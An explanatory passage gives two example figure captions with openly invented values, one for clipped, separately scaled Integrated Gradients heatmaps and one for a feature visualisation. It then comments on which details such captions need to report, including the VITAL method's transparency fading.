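The two captions below are examples with invented values and do not follow an existing standard. The first is for a pair of heatmaps that are clipped, unsigned and scaled separately.

> The maps show Integrated Gradients attributions (black reference image) for the class "gazelle" in two photographs, with probabilities of 0.87 (a) and 0.95 (b). Brightness shows the absolute value of the sum over the colour channels, so a bright pixel may have raised or lowered the probability. Negative attributions make up 40% of the absolute total in (a) and 44% in (b). Each map has its own linear scale, from 0 to its 99th percentile (0.0012 in a, 0.0031 in b), so brightness is not directly comparable between them. The 1%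 of pixels above each limit all have the brightest colour and account for 23% of the absolute total in (a) and 31% in (b). The maps use the viridis colour map without smoothing. Signed values are in the supplement.

With the two limits, a reader can still roughly compare (a) and (b). A pixel halfway up the scale in (b) has an attribution of 0.00155, which is more than the limit in (a). If space is short, the descriptions of the colour map and smoothing could move to the methods section, but the sentences on sign, limits and clipping should stay.

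The caption for a feature visualisation needs to give the generation settings instead.

> This image was optimised from random noise to excite channel 87 in layer 4 (Fourier representation, 512 steps, smoothness penalty 0.1). Its colours and contrast partly reflect these settings. It activates the channel at 11.2, compared with a maximum of 8.4 on 50,000 photographs. It was not changed after optimisation.

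The last sentence would be wrong for an image with faded areas. *VITAL* (2025), a feature-visualisation method, uses a transparency map to hide parts of the image that mattered little during the optimisation. It calculates this map by averaging gradients over all the steps, so nobody could reconstruct it from the finished picture. The caption would need to mention the fading, and the author could show the unfaded image next to the faded one, as *VITAL* does when it examines its noise penalties.
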